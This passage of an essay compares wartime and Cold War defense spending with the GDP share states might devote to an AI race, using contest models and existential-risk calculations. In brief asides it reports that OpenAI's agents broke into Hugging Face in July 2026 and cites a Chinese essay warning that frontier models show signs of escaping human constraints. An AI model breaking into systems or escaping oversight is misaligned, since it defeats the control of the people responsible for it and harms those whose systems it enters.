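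The most common new contract paid a company's costs plus a fixed fee. In the First World War, some contracts had instead paid costs plus a percentage, which rewarded waste. At 10 percent, a company whose costs rose from $100 million to $150 million would see its profit rise from $10 million to $15 million. With a fixed fee of $10 million, the company gained nothing from higher costs, although it still had little reason to reduce them.

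Tax law also made new factories less risky. Companies normally deducted a factory's cost from their taxable profits over many years. From October 1940, they could deduct the full cost of an approved defense plant over five years, so they would recover much of their money even if the orders soon stopped.

Where companies still would not invest, the government built the factories itself and let private firms run them, often with an option to buy them afterwards. According to Higgs, the government provided more than $17 billion, about two thirds of all investment during the war. His table for the Independent Institute shows government investment rising from $4.4 billion in 1940 to $28.5 billion in 1942, while private investment fell from $13.6 billion to $10.4 billion. More than half of the government's net investment in 1942 was defense equipment, so the figures overstate how many factories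 it built.

Secretary of War Henry Stimson openly acknowledged the need for these terms, saying that in a capitalist country "you have got to let business make money out of the process." Higgs, who criticizes the arrangement, cites a study from the time that found returns on net worth of 22 percent for the largest companies and 49 percent for smaller ones.

High profits were awkward when the government was drafting men and rationing food, so Congress taxed excess profits heavily and let officials renegotiate contracts that turned out to be too generous. Companies could accept this because the contracts had already protected them from large losses. The taxes and renegotiation also helped the government defend the war effort as fair.

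The United States government needed companies' managers and engineers as well as their buildings, and it secured the companies' cooperation by taking on most of the risk. The Soviet government did not need to do this because the state owned the factories.

### War agencies invented along the way

The federal government had no organization ready to manage a war economy. Roosevelt created three main agencies in turn before Pearl Harbor, and Tassava judges none of them particularly successful. Executives on loan from private companies worried about profits and market share, while New Deal officials wanted the state to take charge. The army and navy largely ignored both groups.

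In January 1942, Roosevelt set up the War Production Board under Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears Roebuck. By the middle of the year, the government had signed war contracts worth more than the national product of 1941. Nelson persuaded the military to reduce its demands for 1943, arguing that an all-out effort would damage production in later years. His board also began to allocate steel, aluminum and copper among manufacturers. It still could not control the army and navy, so in 1943 Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization under James Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice, to settle disputes.

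According to Harrison, the United States took eighteen months to set up a coherent group of agencies. The Soviet Union took about as long. Stalin first gave individual leaders responsibility for tanks, aircraft, weapons and railways. They saved the arms factories, but by the end of 1941 disorder in coal, steel, electricity and transport threatened the war effort. A central office took control of priorities only toward the end of 1942.

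Britain had a more orderly system of committees, which Sir John Anderson led for much of the war. Germany never achieved full central control. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, could not get authority over labor, which remained under a rival Nazi official. Harrison originally thought this left large reserves of workers and factories unused, but in his 1998 study he concluded that Germany had mobilized its civilian economy early and that most of the slack was waste inside the arms industry.

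Governments could spend enormous sums before their system of controls was finished, but they had to be able to build it quickly. In 1942, military spending reached 31 percent of output in the United States and 61 percent in the Soviet Union, before the control agencies in either country were working properly. The New Deal had already enlarged the American federal government and given it some experience of managing big projects. Controls also affected how much the money bought, since a factory without steel could not fill its orders.

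### Which conditions were necessary

Two conditions best separate the cases where a country spent 40 percent or more of GDP from those where it spent much less. The country was already at war, and its economy could still supply its factories and feed its workers. Britain in 1938 and the United States in 1940 were not yet at war, and Italy could not keep its factories supplied and its workers fed for long. Japan did so only briefly at its peak, before its economy collapsed.

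Each of four conditions was absent in at least one country that passed 40 percent of GDP: a major attack on its own territory, a serious fear of destruction, a finished system of controls, and the direction of civilian workers. These conditions still helped. The fall of France and Pearl Harbor both removed political obstacles within weeks, and fear made people more willing to accept hardship.

The record cannot show whether mobilization required a named enemy, shared sacrifice or an expected end, because all six countries had some version of each. Britain's experience after 1935 shows that naming an enemy is not enough. No government could promise when the war would end, but people knew that victory or defeat would end it. American draftees in 1941 had no such event to wait for, and Congress came within one vote of sending them home.

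The peaks of 40 percent of GDP or more are a poor guide to what people will accept when their government fears a rival but is not at war. Among these six countries, the closer precedents are Germany and the Soviet Union, which spent 17 to 20 percent as dictatorships at peace, and the United States, which spent 11 percent in 1941, when its share was still rising.

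## What states have spent in other wars and emergencies

The six great powers of 1939–45 are a narrow sample because they all fought in the same war. Since 1914, governments have also faced distant wars, limited wars, decades of nuclear rivalry and a pandemic, and the share of GDP they spent on these varied widely.

### The First World War

The most comparable figures for the First World War cover all government spending, not just the military.

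| Percent of GDP | 1913 | Wartime peak | Peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8 | 64 | 1916 |
| Germany | 10 | 59 | 1917 |
| France | 10 | 54 | 1918 |
| Australia | 6 | 17 | 1917–18 |
| Canada | 7 | 17 | 1918 |
| United States | 2 | 17 | 1918 |

Subtracting the 1913 share puts spending on the war itself at roughly 56 percent of GDP for Britain and 49 percent for Germany. Loans to allies made up about a fifth of Britain's war spending. Britain's total spending stayed above half of GDP for three years, so its effort in the Second World War was not unique.

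The French government's spending share rose from 47 percent of GDP in 1916 to 54 percent in 1918, even though real spending fell, because real GDP dropped by a third. Measured against 1913 GDP, spending fell from about 45 percent to 34 percent. Part of a very high share can come from a collapsing economy, as it did in the Soviet Union in 1942.

The United States was richer per head than any of the European powers, yet it spent much less. It entered late and fought across an ocean. Harrison adds that it lent its allies a further 5 percent of GDP, and he finds that distance from the front reduced spending more in the First World War than in the Second. Austria-Hungary was fighting for its existence and broke up in 1918, but its military spending never passed a third of national income and had dropped to a quarter by the last year of the war.

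### Korea and the American Cold War

*NSC 68* described the contest with the Soviet Union as involving "the fulfillment or destruction not only of this Republic but of civilization itself." North Korea invaded the South less than three months after officials finished the paper, and American troops were soon fighting China as well.

U.S. defense outlays nearly quadrupled, from $13.7 billion in fiscal 1950 to $52.8 billion in fiscal 1953, according to the U.S. Government's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 1997, Historical Tables*. Military spending peaked at 15 percent of GDP in 1952, during the Korean War, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *NSC 68* had called the threat existential and estimated that the government could spend more than 50 percent, but the government spent less than a third of that share during the war. Much of the money went to nuclear weapons and forces in Europe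 rather than the fighting in Korea. Taxes paid for nearly all of the buildup, and the federal budget was nearly balanced over fiscal years 1951 to 1953.

American military spending then stayed high as a share of GDP for two decades. EconoFact puts it at 8 to 10 percent from the 1950s through the Vietnam War, about 4.5 percent after that war, and about 6 percent under President Reagan. The Hoover Institution gives similar figures of around 9 percent until the end of the Vietnam War and 5 percent in the 1980s. The share fell mainly because the economy grew faster than military spending.

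America's allies spent a smaller share of GDP on defense. Britain's share reached about 10 percent during the Korean War and then gradually fell to between 4 and 6 percent. West Germany, where a Soviet invasion would have begun, usually spent 3 to 5 percent and relied on American protection.

Nuclear weapons help explain why states facing an existential threat did not return to the spending shares of 1944. Harrison points out that after 1945 a rich country, or a large poor one, could buy devastating military force for a few billion dollars. Once a state could destroy its attacker, more spending on tanks and aircraft would have added little to its security. Whether a government in an AI race would want to spend a wartime share of GDP therefore depends partly on whether each extra dollar still buys an advantage.

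The Cold War is the best evidence of how much a democracy will spend for decades without a general war. In today's economy, 8 to 10 percent of GDP would be roughly $2.6 trillion to $3.3 trillion a year, three to four times current AI investment. But the military already takes about 3 percent of GDP, so the same total would leave only 5 to 7 percent for AI. The federal budget also had more room for such spending in the 1950s, when Medicare did not exist and Social Security was small.

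### The dispute over Soviet spending

The Soviet Union matched American military power with a much smaller economy, so it certainly spent a larger share of its output on defense, though nobody knows how much larger. In the late 1980s the Soviet government published a defense budget of about 20 billion roubles, or 2 to 3 percent of output, which few outsiders believed.

The CIA made its own estimate by counting Soviet troops, tanks, ships and missiles, estimating what they cost in roubles, and dividing the total by its estimate of Soviet national product. Until 1976 this put military spending at 6 to 8 percent of national product. Then the agency concluded that weapons cost about twice as many roubles as it had assumed, and raised its estimate to 11 to 13 percent, although the number of weapons had not changed. Its estimate for the 1980s was about 15 percent or a little more.

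Some critics thought the CIA had also overestimated the Soviet economy, which would make the true defense burden even higher, perhaps 20 to 25 percent. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the real defense budget was 77 billion roubles, almost four times the published one. The next year he put defense spending at 18 percent of national income, a Soviet measure that left out most services, so the same spending would be a smaller share of GDP.

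Most of these estimates of the burden fall between 11 and 20 percent. Harrison argues that the burden lasted for decades because the state controlled where resources went and could hold down consumption. Even 20 percent is only about half of the American peak in 1944.

### Israel after 1973 and today's military burdens

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. Israeli military spending reached about 30 percent of GDP in the mid-1970s and stayed around 20 percent or more into the early 1980s, although the war had lasted less than three weeks. No other democracy has spent such a large share of GDP on its military for years without continuous large-scale fighting.

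American grants and loans paid for much of Israel's imported weaponry, so the share that Israelis financed from their own output was considerably lower. The economy grew slowly, and inflation passed 100 percent a year in 1980. The government cut spending, including defense, as part of an emergency program in 1985.

Israel now spends much less of its GDP on the military, even after several years of war. SIPRI (2026), whose database is the standard source on military spending, estimates that Israel spent 7.8 percent of GDP in 2025. Its spending had nearly doubled in real terms since 2022. American military aid came to $3.8 billion, or about 0.6 percent of Israeli GDP.

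Russia's military spending was an estimated 7.5 percent of GDP in 2025, the fourth year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This was a fifth of government spending, the highest proportion SIPRI has recorded for Russia. The estimate is uncertain because about 79 percent of the national defense budget is classified. Russia has fought the largest war in Europe since 1945 on a smaller share of GDP than the United States spent on its military in the peacetime years of the 1950s.

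Danger alone does not explain these differences. Algeria, which is not at war, spent 8.8 percent of GDP on the military, a larger share than either Russia or Israel. Taiwan spent 2.1 percent, even though China claims its territory and could end its existence as a separate state. Taiwan's government has promised to work toward 5 percent by 2030. China and the United States, the two countries most likely to compete in an AI race, spent 1.7 and 3.1 percent.

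### Ukraine's war economy

Ukraine is the only country whose military spending is now near the peaks of the world wars as a share of GDP. SIPRI estimates that it spent $84.1 billion on its military in 2025, or 40 percent of GDP, up from about 34 percent the year before. The share was 3.7 percent in 2016.

The military took 63 percent of government spending, and Ukraine's partners gave or lent $52.2 billion to support the state budget. Those figures are enough to reconstruct the budget roughly:

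| Ukraine, 2025 | $ billion | Percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 84 | 40 |
| Other government spending | 49 | 23 |
| **Total spending** | **133** | **63** |
| Budget support from abroad | 52 | 25 |
| Taxes, domestic borrowing and other sources | 81 | 39 |

Foreign money slightly exceeded the Ukrainian government's total civilian spending, and the country's own resources roughly matched its military spending. Donors give much of their support for pensions, salaries and other civilian costs, which frees Ukrainian taxes for the army.

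Harrison's distinction between resources used and resources financed at home also applies to Ukraine. Subtracting all the budget support from military spending leaves $32 billion, or 15 percent of GDP, as a lower bound on what Ukraine financed itself. The share it financed therefore lies between 15 and 40 percent of GDP.

Ukraine's war effort uses more than the 40 percent of GDP that SIPRI reports, because SIPRI leaves out the value of weapons that other countries donate from their stocks. The war has also shrunk Ukraine's economy. Real GDP fell by nearly 30 percent in 2022 and was still about a fifth below its prewar level in 2025. The military spending that SIPRI counts would be a little over 30 percent of prewar GDP.

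A state in Ukraine's position without donors would have three ways to fill the gap:

- It could raise taxes and domestic borrowing from 39 to 63 percent of GDP. Even France and Denmark collect less than half of GDP in taxes.
- It could cut civilian spending. Cutting it by a third would release about 8 percent of GDP, enough for a military burden of roughly 23 percent.
- It could create money. Ukraine did this in 2022, when aid was slow to arrive. The central bank bought about 400 billion hryvnias of government bonds, nearly 8 percent of GDP, and inflation passed 26 percent by the end of the year.

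A combination might keep the burden at 25 or 30 percent for a while. It would not replace the foreign currency from aid, which Ukraine needs to import fuel and weapons.

Most of Ukraine's aid in 2025 came as $37.9 billion in loans from the Group of Seven rich democracies. Interest on frozen Russian assets is due to cover the repayments, so the loans add little to Ukraine's future debt burden. A state racing to build AI could not count on similar terms.

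A country with large savings abroad can draw on them instead of relying on donors. Kuwait's military spending exceeded its GDP in 1991, because the Iraqi occupation had wrecked its economy and the government drew on foreign investments to pay the countries that drove Iraq out. The United States has no such reserve, since it owes the rest of the world far more than it owns abroad. It could still borrow, but the best evidence that it could finance spending of 40 percent of GDP itself is its own record in the 1940s.

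Ukraine's economy is small, so its spending of 40 percent of GDP came to $84 billion, about a tenth of what Americans now spend in a year on data centers and computing equipment.

### Pandemic relief in 2020 and 2021

Shortly before the pandemic, the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* found that no other American government program had matched the Second World War in spending. It put defense spending from 1940 to 1945 at a little over $5 trillion in 2019 dollars. Within about a year of the first lockdowns, Congress had approved $4.5 trillion to $5 trillion in pandemic relief.

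Relief and the war were similar only in dollars, since relief came to a little over a fifth of one year's GDP and the war cost more than a full year's. But relief raised federal spending very quickly, from about 21 percent of GDP in fiscal 2019 to 31 percent in fiscal 2020, and spending stayed near 30 percent in 2021. The increase of 10 percentage points in one year is close to the rise in American military spending as a share of GDP between 1940 and 1941.

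Hardly any of the extra money bought goods or labor for the state, and federal purchases of goods and services rose by only about half a percent of GDP. Most of the money went to checks for households, unemployment benefits, forgivable loans to small firms, and grants to states. The government could spend so quickly because it needed no new factories and paid people who had stopped working instead of moving them to other jobs.

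The financing did resemble that of the war. The government borrowed almost all the money, while the Federal Reserve bought huge amounts of bonds and kept interest rates low. Closed shops limited spending somewhat as rationing had, and in April 2020 households saved about a third of their disposable income. When they later spent their savings, supply could not keep up, and inflation reached 9 percent in the summer of 2022. A democracy facing an emergency can evidently approve new borrowing of 10 percent of GDP within weeks, but the pandemic did not test whether it could produce chips and power plants on that scale.

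### The IMF's study of military buildups

Looking only at famous wars selects for extreme cases. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) covers more ground, with data from 164 countries between 1946 and 2024. It defines a boom as a period in which the two-year average of military spending rises by at least 1 percent of GDP, lasting until the share falls. There were 215 booms, 88 percent of them in emerging and developing economies.

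The average boom in defense spending added 2.7 percent of GDP and lasted a little under three years. In its annex, *Defense Spending* (Balima, Bebee and colleagues, 2026) reports an average increase of 3.4 percent of GDP for wartime booms, meaning those close in time to fighting on the country's own soil, and 2.1 percent for the rest. Rich countries at war had the largest average increase, at 4.5 percent of GDP over three and a half years. American defense spending rose by about 41 percentage points of GDP from 1940 to 1944, some fifteen times the increase in the average postwar boom.

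Governments borrowed first and turned to other sources of money later. Deficits widened by 1.1 percent of GDP in the first year, while revenue rose by only 0.2 percent. Over three years, revenue contributed 1.2 percent. Borrowing paid for all of the average temporary spending boom in its first three years, but higher revenue covered about half of one meant to be permanent.

Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver (2026) report in *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* that public debt rose by about 7 percent of GDP within three years, and by 14 percent in wartime. Where governments relied mainly on cutting other programs, civilian spending apart from interest fell by more than 20 percent in real terms, with cuts to health, education and social protection.

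The effect of military buildups on output is harder to measure, because growing economies can afford more weapons and wars destroy output. The IMF's economists looked for buildups that had little to do with a country's own economy. They used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to identify the cause of each of 116 peacetime buildups, then checked every answer by hand. Foreign threats or alliance commitments had caused 59 of them. The estimated multiplier for these 59 was about 1, meaning that output rose by about as much as military spending and the rest of the economy stayed about the same size.

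That result does not extend to a wartime share. Raising spending from 2 to 40 percent of GDP in four years without shrinking the rest of the economy would require GDP to grow about 13 percent a year, which an economy near full employment could not achieve without an extraordinary rise in productivity.

The multiplier for AI might also be lower, because AI investment consists largely of imported equipment. The IMF finds smaller effects in countries that import their weapons. Its estimates are lower for equipment than for wages and running costs, though this difference is not statistically significant.

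### Threat, share and duration

| Case | Threat | Peak share of GDP (percent) | Time near that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, First World War | General war | 64* | 3 years above 50 |
| United States, First World War | Distant general war | 17* | 1 year |
| United States, Second World War | General war after an attack | 43 | 2 years above 40 |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Invasion | 40, with foreign aid | At least 3 years above 33 |
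| Israel, mid-1970s | Hostile neighbors after a surprise attack | 30, with foreign aid | About a decade near or above 20 |
| Soviet Union, Cold War | Nuclear rivalry | 11–20, disputed | Decades |
| United States, Korean War | Limited war and nuclear rivalry | 15 | At least 4 years above 10 |
| United States, Cold War | Nuclear rivalry | 8–10 | About 20 years |
| Israel, 2025 | Regional wars | 7.8 | – |
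| Russia, 2025 | War it started | 7.5 | – |
| Taiwan, 2025 | Possible invasion | 2.1 | – |
| United States, pandemic | Disease | 10 above normal* | 2 years |

\* All government spending, or federal spending for the pandemic. The other rows cover the military.

A Congressional Research Service report, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, calls comparisons of war costs across 230 years "inherently problematic." This table covers a shorter period, but its rows still mix different accounts and very different economies. The rows are also not independent, because the United States and the Soviet Union were responding to each other, and the many countries that fought in the world wars were taking part in the same two events.

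There are too few cases to derive a formula for predicting the share of GDP a state will spend from its level of fear. They do show that 40 percent is possible, and that every country in the table that reached it was fighting a major war at the time. Among countries not fighting a major war, the highest reasonably documented shares are those of Israel, which had help from foreign aid, and the Soviet Union, where a dictatorship imposed the spending. North Korea's share may be similarly high, but the country publishes no reliable accounts.

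During the Cold War, the United States spent about 10 percent of GDP for two decades, with a brief peak of 15 percent. This is the precedent for a democracy that is spending without outside funding and is not fighting a general war. American voters and governments chose this level, though the economy could have supplied more. These figures are a better starting point than 40 percent for predicting what a government would spend on an AI race, but they are not an upper limit.

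## Whether an AI race could make states willing to spend as much

A government in an AI race might expect to gain more from each extra dollar than the nuclear powers did in the Cold War, especially if it believed the winner would dominate the loser permanently. A simple economic model of contests shows how large the prize must be to make a wartime share of GDP look worth spending.

### The incentive to outspend a rival

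Suppose two states compete for a prize worth V, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first state's expected gain is

xV / (x + y) − x

It should keep spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar, which happens when

yV / (x + y)² = 1

The rival faces the same problem, so both end up spending the same amount. Putting y = x into the condition gives V / 4x = 1, or

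x = V / 4

This is the standard case in the survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*. A prize worth 1.6 times annual GDP is therefore enough to justify spending 40 percent of annual GDP. If the prize is worth at least four times annual GDP, each state would want to spend its entire output, and only its economic and political ceilings would limit its spending.

At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent gain of 8 percent of GDP a year is worth 1.6 times GDP, which justifies spending V/4, or 40 percent of GDP, over the whole race. To justify spending that much every year for four years, the prize would have to be worth 6.4 times GDP, equivalent to a permanent gain of 32 percent of GDP a year. A government that feared for the state's survival could easily value the prize at more than that. If it thought defeat would cost the country all its future output, and output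 grew by 2 percent a year, the prize would be worth about 33 times GDP.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas also consider a contest in which the winner takes everything that both sides produce. Each side then puts half of its resources into the contest and no more, because every dollar it spends on fighting reduces the output it hopes to win. Half is close to the share of GDP that Britain spent on the Second World War, but this is probably a coincidence, since the model leaves out allies, imports and the other factors that shaped Britain's war effort.

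These results depend on the strong assumptions that the loser gets nothing, neither side starts ahead, and neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. They also depend on each government acting as a single person who cares only about the average outcome, which leaves out the influence of voters and companies.

The model also assumes a particular link between money and victory. In a more general version, the first state's chance of winning is

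xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

where m measures how decisive a lead in spending is. Each side then spends mV/4, at least for values of m up to 1. If m is one half, the prize has to be twice as large to justify the same spending. At the other extreme, *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) collects proofs that once m reaches 2, the two sides together spend as much as the whole prize is worth. The odds might instead depend on the difference between the two sides' spending, an alternative that Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares with the ratio.

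Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no study that had estimated any of these formulas from real conflicts. Nobody knows what m would be for AI, though it would be low if extra money mostly raised the price of chips. In the model, leaders could rationally be willing to spend 40 percent of GDP if they believed that the prize was very large and that they could win it by spending more.

### Why a close race encourages more spending

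A head start for one side reduces both sides' incentive to spend. Suppose the leader would win with probability q if both sides spent the same amount. In the basic model, each side then spends q(1 − q)V, where V is the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 1.6 times GDP, each side spends 40 percent of GDP in an even race, 26 percent if q is 0.8, and 14 percent if q is 0.9.

Harrison similarly argues that in war, the share of output a country mobilizes matters most when the two sides' economies are evenly matched. A much larger economy can win with a smaller share. In their article *AI Race*, which argues for American competition with China, Prasad and Welch quote Harrison's conclusion that the Allies' larger output and population eventually outweighed the military skill of the Axis.

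The American and Chinese economies are close enough in size for the share of GDP each country spends to matter. At market exchange rates, China's economy is about three fifths as large as America's. In the contest for everything that both sides produce, the two countries would spend the same number of dollars, equal to 40 percent of American GDP and 67 percent of Chinese GDP. Adjusted for lower prices in China, the Chinese economy is about a third larger than the American one, and the shares become 58 percent for the United States and 44 percent for China. Market exchange rates are better for estimating how many chips a country could buy abroad, while the adjusted figures are better for estimating how many local builders and engineers it could pay.

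Current spending is much less even. China spends roughly $75 billion a year on data centers, or about 0.4 percent of its GDP. To match the $840 billion that Americans spend on data centers and computing equipment, it would have to spend 4 to 5 percent of its GDP. The gap between the two countries' models is smaller than the gap in spending. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in Hamiltonian Journal by the political science student Benson Pham, says China's lag has shrunk from years to months.

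"We're leading China by a lot," President Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). A president who believes this has less reason to mobilize than one who thinks China is about to catch up.

### What a society should pay to reduce the risk from AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) also arrives at very large shares of GDP, but it calculates what a society should spend on preventing AI from killing everyone. Its figures do not measure how much a state should spend to build AI before a rival does.

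He starts from the value US agencies place on a life when they judge safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In his main case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk.

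| Jones's assumptions | Best yearly spending (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5 |

In the main case, the spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also tried 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the combinations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or the money did too little to reduce it.

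In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that even people who think the risk is very low should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year. They assume that the payments buy complete safety, which is a more generous assumption than Jones's.

A government could apply the same arithmetic to racing if it thought defeat would put its citizens' lives at risk. It would then have to subtract any danger that the race itself creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario in which three competing labs have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they put into research cuts the chance to about 4 percent. These numbers depend on the scenario's assumptions and are not estimates of the real risk. But if racing adds anything like that much danger, the high value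 of life becomes a reason to slow down. A Quality Digest article about Jones's work likewise presents safety research as something to fund with money taken out of the AI race.

Governments also tend to spend less than such calculations imply they should. Jones cites his earlier estimate that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the deaths from Covid-19. The actual loss from reduced economic activity was about 4 percent. The comparison is imperfect, because shutting down the economy could prevent only some of the deaths, but it is a reason not to treat a calculated willingness to pay as a forecast of spending.

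### A named rival but no attack

The US government already names China as its rival in AI. The US-China commission's 2024 plan for a Manhattan Project-style program included multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which puts government orders ahead of everyone else's.

The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* points out that the commission's nearly 800-page report never justifies this proposal, and suggests that someone probably inserted it to test the reaction. The proposal is evidence that some people in Washington want a state-led race, but weak evidence that Congress would pay for one.

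The Trump administration made the same comparison when it launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The president's order called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." In practice, the mission connects the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their scientific data so that researchers can use AI to make discoveries faster. Representatives of 24 technology companies discussed it at the White House that December (Long 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*). Pham, who wants a much larger effort, complains that the mission has no way to coordinate the companies that build the biggest AI systems.

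China's government does not describe the contest in the same way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the race between the two countries is largely a Western fiction and that the real race is between American companies. Pham takes the opposite view and points to a $138 billion Chinese state investment fund. But the fund will spread its money over twenty years, which is about 0.04 percent of Chinese GDP a year. Beijing clearly wants to lead in AI, but it isn't spending at the level of a state that thinks its survival is at stake.

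In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay shows that the fear of destruction has reached official circles in China. But the danger it describes comes from AI itself, which gives China more reason to spend money on safety than to outspend the United States.

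Neither country has suffered an attack that would raise AI spending the way the fall of France raised American military spending. The biggest shock of 2026 came from an American company, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. By September the White House had responded to a series of such failures with a one-page agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the agreement as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding," but Gan notes that it contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. A similar attack by Chinese agents on an American power grid would probably have produced a very different response.

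### Who would make the sacrifice, and for how long

Many Americans fear AI, but that fear does not necessarily make them want to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent said that AI threatens humanity's future. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development.

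Politicians also seem to doubt that voters will make sacrifices for AI, whereas wartime governments asked households to give up new cars and much of their meat. In March 2026, technology companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised that their new data centers would not raise household electricity prices. The Trump administration has made the same promise, and the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) presents the companies' commitment as a victory for consumers.

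Wartime sacrifices also had an expected end. Whether an AI race has one depends on the kind of race. Prasad and Welch distinguish a *definite* race, which has a finish line and a permanent winner, from an *indefinite* one, in which each side must constantly keep up and a loser can recover. They classify the AI race as indefinite, like the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War.

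If no one can win the whole prize, the simple contest model exaggerates the incentive to spend. The closest precedent would then be American military spending in the Cold War, at 8 to 10 percent of GDP. Leaders who expected the first superintelligence to decide the race could instead ask for a short emergency effort, but they would still have to persuade voters that it would end the race, and soon.

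### Control without a large budget

The US government has moved faster to control AI than to fund it. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). An executive order in June called for a voluntary system to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

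The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. An analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the leading companies at the White House in August to settle the voluntary framework.

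These events make it more plausible that the US government would take charge of AI companies in an emergency. They provide little evidence about whether it would spend more on AI, since controlling the release of a model costs almost nothing.

### The case that governments will mobilize

Governments' present attitudes may be a poor guide to what they would do after a shock. Britain and the United States both changed policy within months once Germany began to win. Pham finds the same pattern in later American policy. The Soviet Sputnik satellite led the United States to create DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Japan's success in semiconductors led to SEMATECH, a research consortium that the government and chip companies funded together.

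He also argues that companies cannot solve some of AI's physical problems without the state. A new data center may wait up to seven years to connect to the electricity grid. Power lines cross many jurisdictions, and new nuclear plants need licenses. A government that wanted AI badly enough could push these projects through.

Ye (2024), in *On War*, gives a theoretical reason to expect states to make an extreme effort. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz thought that each side in a war pushes the other toward using all its strength. In real wars, three things hold both sides back: war does not come as a complete surprise, a country cannot use all its forces in a single blow, and the result is never final. Ye argues that an intelligence explosion could remove all three restraints. A state that expected to lose permanently within months would have no reason to save resources for later.

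Fear of losing an AI race could lead states to spend heavily even if the danger were not real. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a large AI advantage would not let a country safely invade a nuclear power. The weaker state could hide or disperse its weapons, and the stronger one could never fully test its plan to destroy them. If leaders accept this, they will no longer expect losing the race to mean losing the state, and winning will be worth less to them. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so they might mobilize against a Chinese breakthrough that was technically impossible.

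States might also get a clear warning. If AI replaced millions of workers before it could improve itself, every government would notice while there was still time to act. If the same system could do both, the warning might come too late for a state to build anything of its own.

These arguments make some kind of state-led effort quite likely if governments come to expect a decisive breakthrough, but they give less reason to expect spending at a wartime share of GDP. Pham invokes the War Production Board but proposes a consortium with matched public and private money, modeled on SEMATECH, which received about $870 million from the government over its life. Epoch AI's estimate for a national project assumes a budget below 1 percent of GDP. Even the Manhattan Project, which some people take as their model, was a small part of the war effort.

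### Private money and priority orders

The government has less reason to pay for AI while companies are already paying for it. Six companies are investing at a rate of about $1 trillion a year, and Gan's model suggests that competition for commercial leadership is a powerful motive on its own. In his scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if they followed a common rule chosen for their joint benefit.

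However, private investment would fall well short of a wartime share of GDP. Investors need to expect a profit, and they would have little prospect of one if the government kept the best models secret. A state that took more control of the race would therefore have to pay for more of it.

The government could begin with computers that already exist. A DX rating would give it priority over other customers for new chips and for time in commercial data centers. Hyperdimensional explains that the rating does not allow the government to seize property, so it would still have to pay, but it could get the computing power much sooner than by building its own.

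Gan assumes that labs use half of their computing power for research on new capabilities. If that were roughly true, diverting all the rest from customers and safety work would double the computing power available for research. The government could do this only once, and businesses that relied on AI would suffer, but most of that loss would not appear in the federal budget. Military spending understated the cost of the world wars in a similar way, because governments paid conscripts less than they could have earned as civilians. A state could therefore make a huge effort in an AI race while its measured spending stayed well below 40 percent of GDP.

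### Agreement or sabotage

In the basic contest, both sides would be better off splitting the prize and spending nothing. Each would save V/4 and have the same expected winnings as before. But each could then win almost everything by secretly spending a little.

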